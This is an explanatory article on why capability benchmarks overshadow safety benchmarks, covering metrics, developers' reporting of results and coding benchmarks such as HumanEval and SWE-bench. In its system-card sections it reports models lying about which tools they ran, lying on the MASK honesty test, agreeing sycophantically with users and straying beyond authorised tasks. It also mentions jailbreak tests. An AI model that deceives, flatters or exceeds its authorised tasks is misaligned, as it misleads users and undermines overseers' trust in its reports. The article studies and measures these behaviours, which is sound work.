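# Why capability benchmarks crowd out safety benchmarks in applied machine learning

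## What do capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks measure?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer systems learn from data how to do a task, such as reading a scan or writing code, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and rank the systems by their scores. Capability benchmarks measure how well a system performs a task, while safety benchmarks measure how often or how badly it causes harm or helps someone else cause it.

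Critics complain that capability gets most of the attention and that safety suffers as a result. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarking and concluded that cultural, commercial and competitive pressures often favour record scores "at the expense of broader societal concerns". Testing the critics' complaint requires defining its terms first, because people use "safety" for several different things and "crowding out" for several different claims.

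### The four parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task (called a learning problem), a dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits. The task is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image. The dataset pairs each image with the right answer, and its makers set some images aside for the test. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly, and the leaderboard ranks systems by it. Current methods reach about 99.87 per cent, so MNIST no longer distinguishes between good systems. Researchers call this saturation.

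In a much-cited 2021 definition by Raji and colleagues, quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a benchmark is a combination of data and a metric that people take to represent some task or ability. Eriksson and colleagues add that a research community typically chooses it as a shared basis for comparison. Adoption is therefore almost part of the definition, and a safety test that nobody runs is a benchmark only in a weak sense.

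Of the four parts, the metric matters most here. For a system f and n test cases, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the error score is an average:

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

The symbol ℓ stands for the penalty on a single case. When the metric is accuracy, the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but the formula allows other penalties. A benchmark's makers could set a higher penalty for recommending a fatal dose than for ordering a needless blood test, and the same tasks and data might then rank models differently.

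The average also has a limited meaning. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions for treating it as an estimate of how the system would do on new cases: the test cases played no part in building the system, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Concluding from a good MNIST score that a system is good at reading handwriting takes extra assumptions, which somebody has to defend. Construct validity is the usual name for the underlying question of whether a test measures what its makers say it measures.

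### What makes a benchmark a safety benchmark

Capability and safety benchmarks share these four parts but differ in what the score counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them under given conditions. It defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A thorough safety benchmark would therefore report how often each kind of failure happens and how severe it is.

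One system can score higher than another on capability but lower on safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 and the much later GPT-5. As a matter of description, GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, but one might still judge it worse on safety because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 cannot.

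*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) is an example of a safety benchmark in medicine. It gives AI systems the kind of written question that a general physician sends to a specialist. The dataset has 100 cases that physicians rebuilt from real consultations, with ten reworded variants of each. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases by how far the benefit outweighs the harm. The metrics include the share of cases in which a system makes a potentially severe error, and a combined score that gives worse errors more weight. The benchmark also has a public leaderboard, so it has all four parts.

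A benchmark's label is weak evidence of what it measures, so counting safety benchmarks requires checking how each one is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge (the average of the success rates on safe and on unsafe records) had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When the metric was instead the share of safe records that a model correctly identified as safe, the correlation on the same data fell to 0.16.

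### Which harms

Three kinds of harm matter for what follows, and a test for one tells little about the others.

**Harm in ordinary use** occurs when an honest user makes a normal request and the system fails. For example, a programmer asks for a login page and gets code that works but lets an intruder in, or a nurse asks for a dose and gets one ten times too high. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, also count, and they made up more than 80 per cent of severe errors in the tests by Wu and colleagues. A system cannot become safe in this sense by giving no advice. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser that does nothing, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

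Misuse benchmarks test requests where the user wants the harm, such as a working piece of malware, and score whether the system refuses or how far it gets. A better programmer usually leaves fewer accidental security holes, but also writes better malware if they agree to write it.

**Unequal treatment of groups.** A system can do well on average but badly for some of the people it serves. If it is right for 76 of 80 patients in one group and 14 of 20 in another, its accuracy is 90 per cent overall, but 95 per cent for the larger group and 70 per cent for the smaller. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) separates such gaps from biased associations, such as a stereotype in generated text, because a system may have either fault without the other.

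A model's score on one behaviour may not predict its score on another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared 18 models on R-Judge and on AgentHarm, which measures how far agents carry out harmful tasks. It found almost no correlation (0.02) between a model's rank for labelling safe records as safe on R-Judge and its rank for safety on AgentHarm. A hospital that wants to know about dosing errors therefore learns little from a supplier's high score on refusing dangerous requests.

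### One set of results, two rankings

Suppose two systems each give treatment advice on the same 100 cases. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a "severe" outcome, in the World Health Organization's sense, as one that calls for life-saving or other major intervention, with a shortened life or major lasting damage. This example roughly follows that definition but also counts deaths as severe, which the WHO scale puts in a separate class.

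| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 86 |
| Errors, not severe | 5 | 13 |
| Severe errors | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Cases with a severe error | 5% | 1% |

A ranks first for accuracy, but B ranks first for avoiding severe harm, with one dangerous answer to A's five. These severe-error rates are modest by current standards. Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

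Ranking classifiers by accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, accuracy equals one minus twice the average loss per case if a false alarm and a miss each carry a loss of one half. The equation fails when the losses are unequal. In criminal sentencing, for example, a person who optimises accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal systems do not.

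If an ordinary error has a weight of 1 and a severe error has a weight of w, system A's errors total 5 + 5w and system B's total 13 + w. B's total is lower when w is greater than 2. So anyone who thinks a severe error is more than twice as bad as an ordinary one should prefer B, and that is a modest assumption in medicine.

The non-severe errors can still matter. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Their score is more complicated than a sum of these weights, but a simple sum shows the effect. If all the non-severe errors are mild, A totals 125 and B totals 37. If they are all moderate, the totals are 160 and 128, so B still does better. But if A's five are mild and B's thirteen are moderate, A does slightly better, with 125 against B's 128. The number of severe errors is a better guide than accuracy here, but an incomplete one. The researchers also chose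 the weights because the ranking of models stayed stable around those values, rather than by asking patients how much worse a severe harm is.

The two systems made only six severe errors in total, so a split of five to one or worse would occur about a fifth of the time even if A and B were equally dangerous. The four-point gap in accuracy, measured on 100 cases, is no more reliable. A real comparison would need many more cases, especially for rare harms.

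This mathematics is well established. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) presents the error rate as a special case of expected cost, a metric in which the evaluator assigns a cost to each type of error according to its severity. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), which covers medical image analysis, recommends cost-based metrics when some mistakes are worse than others and someone can estimate by how much. In its example, a missed finding is weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm. Fields that rank their systems by accuracy alone therefore already have a formula available, but someone has to supply the costs, and agreeing on those is harder than marking answers right or wrong.

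### Three meanings of "crowding out"

When a field's leaderboards all rank by accuracy, a critic who says that capability has crowded out safety might mean that safety benchmarks don't exist, that they exist but aren't used, or that capability work has displaced them. These claims call for different remedies, since building another safety benchmark doesn't help a field that ignores the ones it has.

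To say that a safety benchmark is missing is to claim that nobody has built one for the task. Supporting this claim requires an inventory of benchmarks by field and by harm, based on a search wide enough that it would be likely to find one if it existed. As a general claim it is false, because Yu and colleagues found 210 safety benchmarks to review. A narrower claim, that few benchmarks could fully distinguish between A and B, is better supported. By their count, 79 per cent of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

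**Unused** benchmarks exist, but developers do not run them or do not publish the results. Establishing this requires a sample of systems and a record of which safety and capability results each developer reported, so an inventory of benchmarks is not enough. Reuel and colleagues show how much work this can involve. They coded 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, for seven kinds of social impact. Such documents show what developers reported, but a developer may have run a test and kept the result private. Claims about which tests developers ran therefore also need interviews or internal records.

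**Displaced** is the only causal claim of the three. It says that capability work reduces safety work. Even a lopsided count of benchmarks or reports cannot show this, because the imbalance could have other causes. Automated grading could be one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. If capability is easier to score, capability benchmarks would multiply and safety benchmarks would lag even if neither took anything from the other.

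A study could provide good evidence of displacement by tracking a resource that capability and safety work compete for, such as staff time, grant money or places at a conference, and showing that it moved from safety to capability work. A study could also compare similar fields, only some of which acquired a popular capability leaderboard, and check whether safety work then fell behind in those. Testimony is weaker evidence. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that social-impact disclosures get low priority unless product adoption or legal compliance depends on them. That is evidence of weak demand for safety results, but demand could be just as weak if capability leaderboards had never existed.

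Eriksson and colleagues also make a displacement claim when they write "at the expense of" in their review. They started from well-cited critiques and followed the citations, which is a sound way to learn what critics believe but cannot show what would have happened without competition from capability benchmarks. They also report that releases of AI benchmarks grew at an unprecedented rate from 2023, especially in safety, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim. In a survey by Röttger and colleagues, about 46 per cent of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and another 15 datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. Safety benchmarking might have grown even faster without the competition, and anyone defending the displacement claim has to argue this, because the survey did not find an outright decline.

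## How much less often are safety results reported than capability results?

Developers of leading AI models publish capability scores more often than safety scores. One count of published results found a ratio of about seven to one, but corrections and different choices of tests lower it to four to one or two to one.

### Seven models in the AI Index

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has two tables covering the same seven models. The first lists nine capability benchmarks, including MMLU, SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics). The second lists nine benchmarks for "responsible AI", a broad label that includes safety, fairness and truthfulness. A tick means the developer reported a result.

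The capability table has ticks in 36 of its 63 cells (57 per cent), while the responsible-AI table has ticks in 5 of 63 (8 per cent). According to Stanford HAI, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks.

That last finding is wrong. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives scores on three of the nine tests, but the column for Grok 4.1 is empty. The model scored 84 to 87 per cent on the three parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. It solved 39 per cent of the hacking challenges in Cybench. Its win rate was zero on MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a codeword.

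Gemini 3's column is also empty, but Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported a score of 72.1 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, a variant of the SimpleQA test of factual accuracy. Stanford HAI counted variants of MMLU in the capability table, so this variant should count too.

| Model | Capability results (of 9) | Responsible-AI results, as published (of 9) | Responsible-AI results, corrected (of 9) |
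|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (of 63) | 36 | 5 | 9 |

The corrections raise the share of filled responsible-AI cells to 14 per cent and lower the ratio from about 7:1 to 4:1. The capability table may also have omissions, so the 4:1 ratio is approximate. Still, another 27 responsible-AI results would have to be missing to close the gap.

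### Which tests count as safety tests

The ratio also depends on which rows are counted, and several of the nine responsible-AI rows are hard to classify. Cybench scores a model by the share of hacking challenges it solves, which makes it a capability benchmark in the sense used here. A high score is worrying if criminals can use the model, but welcome to a security team that wants help finding its own weak points. xAI lists Cybench, WMDP and MakeMeSay under "dual-use capabilities", and Google announced its SimpleQA Verified score alongside results in reasoning and mathematics. All four results added above therefore come from rows that measure an ability, and a stricter count would exclude them.

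Some rows counted as capability results could also be counted as safety results. Anthropic lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its tests of dangerous autonomy in one of its system cards, so a developer can use the same benchmark to advertise a model and to assess its risks.

The nine rows also miss a good deal of safety testing. The Grok 4.1 card has results on a dozen tests that other organisations built, but the Index has rows for only three of them. The missing tests include AgentHarm and MASK, which uses 1,000 questions to check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. At least one developer has published safety scores that got worse. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 lied on 49 per cent of MASK questions, against 43 per cent for its predecessor, Grok 4. In a test of sycophancy, where the user suggests a wrong answer, it agreed with the user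 19 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for Grok 4.

Age may explain some of the empty cells. The responsible-AI benchmarks for which Stanford HAI gives dates come from 2021 to 2024, and safety benchmarks saturate just as capability benchmarks do. Only GPT-5.2 has a tick for StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and that tick is for an altered version. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company removed every example that all its models had handled safely, because the test was otherwise "highly saturated". A developer who drops a saturated test hides very little. But developers still report MMLU, even though it is as old as any test in the responsible-AI table and top models score very high on it.

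A more basic problem for applied fields is that even a full table would show little about harm in ordinary use. HarmBench, StrongREJECT, WMDP and Cybench all concern misuse. BBQ tests for bias based on social stereotypes, and SimpleQA counts factual errors without measuring whether they would hurt anyone. No row covers security holes in ordinary code or dangerous medical advice.

### Newer releases

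Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide a second count in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to find out whether benchmarks with similar labels agree, and their appendix records which of the 56 appeared in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. They chose the benchmarks to cover a wide range of concepts, so the sample does not favour tests that developers already like to report.

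Of the 11 releases, 8 included at least one capability result from the 56 sampled benchmarks, twice as many as the 4 that included at least one safety result. All 8 used MMLU or its harder variant, MMLU-Pro. BBQ appeared in 3 of the 4 releases with safety results, and the other, Grok 4.1's, used WMDP and a sycophancy test. Two releases used none of the 56 benchmarks.

The sample has 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Only one of the capability benchmarks, MMLU, and three of the safety benchmarks appeared in any of the releases. Most benchmarks of both kinds go unused in product releases, but capability has a few tests that nearly everyone reports, which makes comparison possible. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need several turns of interaction, such as SWE-bench Verified and the tests of AI agents, so the true number of both kinds of result is higher.

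BBQ is the closest thing to a standard safety test in these releases, but it may be a weak one. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. If they are right, some of the few safety results in the table are partly capability results.

An empty cell can also mean that the results came late. Grok 4.20 is one of the two releases with nothing from the sample. Its beta came out on 17 February 2026, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use and loss of control, is dated 7 April, seven weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had also released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI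 had also released models before their system cards.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a later case in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. When Google announced an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower mode for hard problems, it reported scores of 84.6 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test and 48.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but at first included no safety results. Developers have every reason to publish capability scores on launch day, but when safety results arrive weeks later, people are already using the model.

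### Reporting on social impacts since 2022

The AI Index and Desai and colleagues give snapshots, while Reuel and colleagues show a trend for a different set of harms. They scored reports on seven impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report got 0 for not mentioning an impact, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context.

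Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. In a regression that controlled for year and developer type, developers' own reports scored lower on all seven impacts. Their odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower, depending on the impact.

These two averages are not directly comparable. The researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for work on the seven impacts, so their sample left out most papers that ignored an impact. They included developers' reports whether or not the reports covered an impact, and counted each omission as a zero. The 2.64 shows that outsiders who test for these harms usually explain what they did, but it does not measure how many models get tested. Websites that rank models add little information about these harms. Stanford HAI reports that Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and Arena mostly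 evaluate reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling.

The developers' low score of 0.77 is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the comparison. If anything, it overstates how much they report at release. The study's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports average only 0.56, so the 0.77 presumably also includes results that developers published later. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports, about 15 of 186, mentioned the working conditions of data workers and moderators.

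The quarterly figures also show how reporting changed. The table below combines them by year, weighting each quarter by its number of models.

| Release year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

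The overall score halved in three years. Environmental reporting fell the most, from nearly 2 to nearly 0. Reuel and colleagues found a significant decline starting in the third quarter of 2023, but in these raw averages most of the drop came before that quarter and in 2025, with a small recovery in between. Bias reporting fell by about two fifths, mostly between 2023 and 2024. Reporting on sensitive content declined less, and one developer told the researchers that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test for it very intensively.

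A change in the mix of models cannot be the whole explanation for this fall, because the researchers also found declines across successive releases from the same developer. Meta reported bias in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one, and the researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The mix may still explain part of the fall, since the 2022 sample is small and later years include many more releases, some of them minor versions of the same model.

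The last quarter in the study goes against the trend. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the average for all seven impacts rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. Environmental reporting kept falling, from 0.27 to 0.18. It's too early to call this a recovery, because the third quarter has only 11 models. Four reports with full marks for bias would produce the new bias average even if the other seven scored zero.

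Reuel and colleagues did not score capability results, so their study cannot be used to measure how far social-impact reporting lags behind capability reporting. It also leaves out loss of control and help with weapons or hacking, topics that now fill much of a typical system card. This omission affects which developers look diligent. Anthropic, which has the most ticks in the published responsible-AI table, averages only 0.51 here, below Google (1.30), Meta (1.18) and OpenAI (0.74). It scored zero for environmental costs and for working conditions, and 0.11 for privacy. A developer may have scored lower because it cut its reporting on bias, even if it was expanding its tests for bioweapons at the same time.

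### Safety benchmarks are multiplying

One argument against crowding out is that the number of safety benchmarks has grown quickly. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found two safety benchmarks for AI agents from 2023 and a total of 40 by March 2026, with the sharpest growth in 2025. Their count excludes tests that only look at a chatbot's text, so most of the safety benchmarks counted in earlier reviews are in addition to these 40.

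Safety also has about as many benchmarks as some popular capability topics. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 benchmarks from recent model releases and from the 2025 programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Twenty-two dealt with safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), compared with 24 for coding and 14 for mathematics. The collection includes only benchmarks with answers that a program can check, so the counts don't cover the whole field, but they do show that researchers still build safety benchmarks.

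The new benchmarks have not produced a common standard. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They got 0.10, which is no better than chance. The four benchmarks cover different risks, so some disagreement is natural, but a developer who reports only one of them can pick the one on which its model does best. Also, 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour and not usefulness, so a model that refused every request would do very well on them.

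The quality of safety benchmarks may be a further obstacle to reporting. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent inspect the individual tasks in each benchmark for faults such as missing instructions or wrong answers. It reported major faults in 42.2 per cent of the safety and alignment tasks, against 14.1 per cent of the coding tasks. The agent also makes mistakes. On three benchmarks whose faults others had already listed, between 41 and 58 per cent of its findings exactly matched a listed fault, although some of the rest were real faults missing from the lists. The 42.2 per cent figure is therefore rough, but a threefold difference gives developers a legitimate reason to prefer their own safety tests.

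Outsiders run some shared safety benchmarks whether or not developers report them, so looking only at developers' releases understates how much these benchmarks are used. Stanford HAI, for example, has results for several leading models on AILuminate, a general safety benchmark. Some of the models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, and all did worse under deliberate attack.

### Testing behind closed doors

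Developers also test for safety without shared benchmarks. Stanford HAI says the empty cells in its tables do not mean that companies ignore safety, because they run internal evaluations and have people attack their models to find weaknesses.

The table gives GPT-5.2 a single tick, which misses much of its safety testing. OpenAI's card for the model covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in emails, false statements, deception, stereotypes and biological weapons, among other things. Most of the tests are OpenAI's own. In the stereotype test, the user gives a typically male or female name and makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a fairy tale, and a second model grades the answers for harmful differences. For deception, OpenAI sampled real conversations from a trial before release and estimated that the model was deceptive 1.6 per cent of the time, for example by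 lying about which tools it had run.

Tests like that last one have an advantage over public benchmarks because the conversations they use are closer to harm in ordinary use than a fixed list of dangerous requests is. But only the developer has those conversations, so nobody else can repeat the test or run it on a rival model.

A developer's results can be hard to compare even with its own earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives its automated safety results only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as −10.4 per cent for text safety. Readers cannot work out from these changes how often either model breaks the rules, and Google DeepMind warns that the figures are not comparable with those in its earlier cards. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI found that its previous refusal results had covered only the English prompts in a test meant to cover six languages.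 Outsiders could hardly have caught the mistake, since the prompts are private. OpenAI (2026) revised some of its alignment tests less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix.

More recent system cards follow the same pattern. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used in-house tests of disallowed content and deception mainly to check that the model was no worse than earlier ones. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has sections on child safety, self-harm, weapons and sycophancy, along with "MASK-Rectified", an altered version of a public benchmark. Developers now report on many kinds of harm, but they still have few scores that a buyer could compare.

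Some of these private tests affect what a company does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability, and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections as a result. Later the same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

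In that case, a safety result stopped a product that the company had planned to sell, contrary to a strong form of the crowding-out claim. The counts above would not include it, because an unreleased model has no release report. But this is only one case, from a company that sets its own standards. Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but they can't tell how close other models came to failing.

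### Which kind of crowding out?

Safety benchmarks for general-purpose models clearly exist, and the number for AI agents has grown twentyfold in about three years. Safety benchmarks for particular jobs, such as prescribing or writing secure code, could still be scarce, but the tables have no rows that would show whether they are.

The claim that safety benchmarks go unused has much better support, though "unreported in a comparable form" is more accurate than "unused". Developers plainly do test for safety, but they rarely publish results on the same safety benchmarks as their competitors. A company that already has a large private test suite needs a reason to run a shared test as well and publish the score, rather than a reason to start testing.

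It is much harder to show that reporting capability results displaces safety results. If it did, the models with the most capability results should have the fewest safety results, but the seven models in the AI Index show no such pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 ties for the most results of both kinds, Grok 4.1 has three responsible-AI results and no capability results, and Llama 4 Maverick has few of one and none of the other. Seven models are too few to rule out a trade-off, and published results are a poor guide to how a company divides its staff and computing power.

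The decline that Reuel and colleagues measured is the best evidence for displacement here, since reporting on bias and the environment shrank while competition over capability intensified. But other explanations fit it equally well. Developers have become more secretive in general. According to Stanford HAI, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A company that won't reveal how much computing power it used can't say much about its emissions. Attention may also have moved from bias to weapons and hacking, which would mean that one kind of safety work displaced another.

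Researchers could separate these explanations by scoring the capability results in the same 186 release reports on the same scale from 0 to 3. If capability results became vaguer at the same rate, general secrecy would be the likelier cause. If they stayed detailed while the reporting on bias became vaguer, secrecy alone could not explain the decline, and the case for displacement would be stronger.

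## What do software engineering benchmarks count, and what do they leave out?

Researchers have tested AI-written code for security for almost as long as they have tested whether it works. HumanEval, the benchmark that set the pattern for functional testing, came out in July 2021, and a large security test of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot followed in August. But five years later, coding leaderboards rank models mainly by functional tests and rarely consider security, as Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues observe in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026).

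### From HumanEval to SWE-bench Verified

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval and Codex, an OpenAI model, a modified version of which powered Copilot. HumanEval has 164 short problems, which the researchers wrote by hand because models had already trained on so much public code. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The program counts as correct if it passes all the problem's unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, which run it on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems on its first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

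This was an improvement. Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its similarity to a reference solution, although two programs can do the same job with very different text. Chen and colleagues showed that incorrect programs from Codex often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a common similarity measure. Running the code is a better test of whether it works, and programmers do the same.

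"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", which introduced HumanEval, also contains a small test for insecure code. Chen and colleagues prompted Codex models of several sizes to set up encryption, collected about 30,000 programs, and counted how many used settings that experts agree are unsafe, such as keys that are too short. They picked these settings partly because a program could check for them. The models often used unsafe settings, and larger models were not reliably better. The test had prompts and a scoring rule, as a benchmark does, but the researchers put it in an appendix, while they gave HumanEval a name, mentioned it in the abstract and released it in a public repository.

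HumanEval's scoring rule became a standard too. A model can make several attempts at a problem, so Chen and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts works. They generate n programs, count the c that pass, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random all fail. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. A model's score is the average of this chance over all the problems. A program that passes the tests adds to c whether or not it has a security hole.

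HumanEval's tests were also too weak to catch many ordinary bugs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) increased the number of tests about eightyfold. Scores fell by up to 19.3 per cent with one attempt per problem and up to 28.9 per cent with a hundred, and some models changed places in the ranking.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, replaced these exercises with real maintenance work. Each task comes from a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. Its change must pass the tests that the original fix made pass, without breaking tests that already passed, and the model can't see any of these tests. Many tasks were vague or had faulty tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which it published in August 2024 as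 SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly for safety. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted to track how well models could act on their own, because that ability was part of its framework for judging dangerous capabilities. But the score counts only completed tasks, and it became a standard figure in product launches.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 4.4 per cent to 79.2 per cent by December 2025 and 97 per cent by September 2026. By then OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February. The first was faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions because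 they required a function name that the task never mentioned. The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

The later score of 97 per cent fits this diagnosis. OpenAI had judged about 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A system that scores 97 per cent fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Memorised answers would explain this, although newer models may also be better at guessing what a badly specified test requires.

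OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reported that the top score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

Both audits checked whether the tests judged function correctly, but not whether the accepted programs were secure. At least three engineers reviewed each of the 1,699 original tasks, six reviewed each of the 138, and five reviewed each of the 286 tasks that OpenAI flagged in Pro, for a total of more than 7,000 individual reviews across the three rounds. Keeping a capability benchmark usable took a lot of skilled labour, but nobody has shown that any of it would otherwise have gone to security testing.

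### Early security tests and what they missed

*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a 2021 study by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, tested Copilot in programming situations where serious security weaknesses tend to arise. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. The researchers chose risky situations on purpose, so the figure does not apply to everyday code, but the study showed that a popular tool made dangerous mistakes in those situations.

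Such mistakes are easy to miss because the code does what the programmer asked. *SALLM* (Siddiq, Santos and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing the security of generated code, gives an example in which Copilot writes a database query. Copilot's first suggestion works, but it puts the user's input directly into the query, so an attacker can type in their own commands. The code would pass a functional test with an ordinary input. Programmers may miss the problem too. Siddiq and colleagues cite an experiment with 47 people in which those using an AI model wrote less secure code than the others but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

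Security benchmarks soon followed, including SecurityEval in 2022 and CyberSecEval in 2023. Both relied on static analysis, in which a program searches the code for known insecure patterns without running it. This takes little effort and works on thousands of samples, but it misses insecure code that matches no known pattern. When SecurityEval's developers tested Copilot's code, the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46 per cent of samples, while people reading the code found it in 73.84 per cent. Santos de Moura and colleagues, who report this comparison, say CyberSecEval's own detector did much better, catching 79 per cent of the cases that people had identified.

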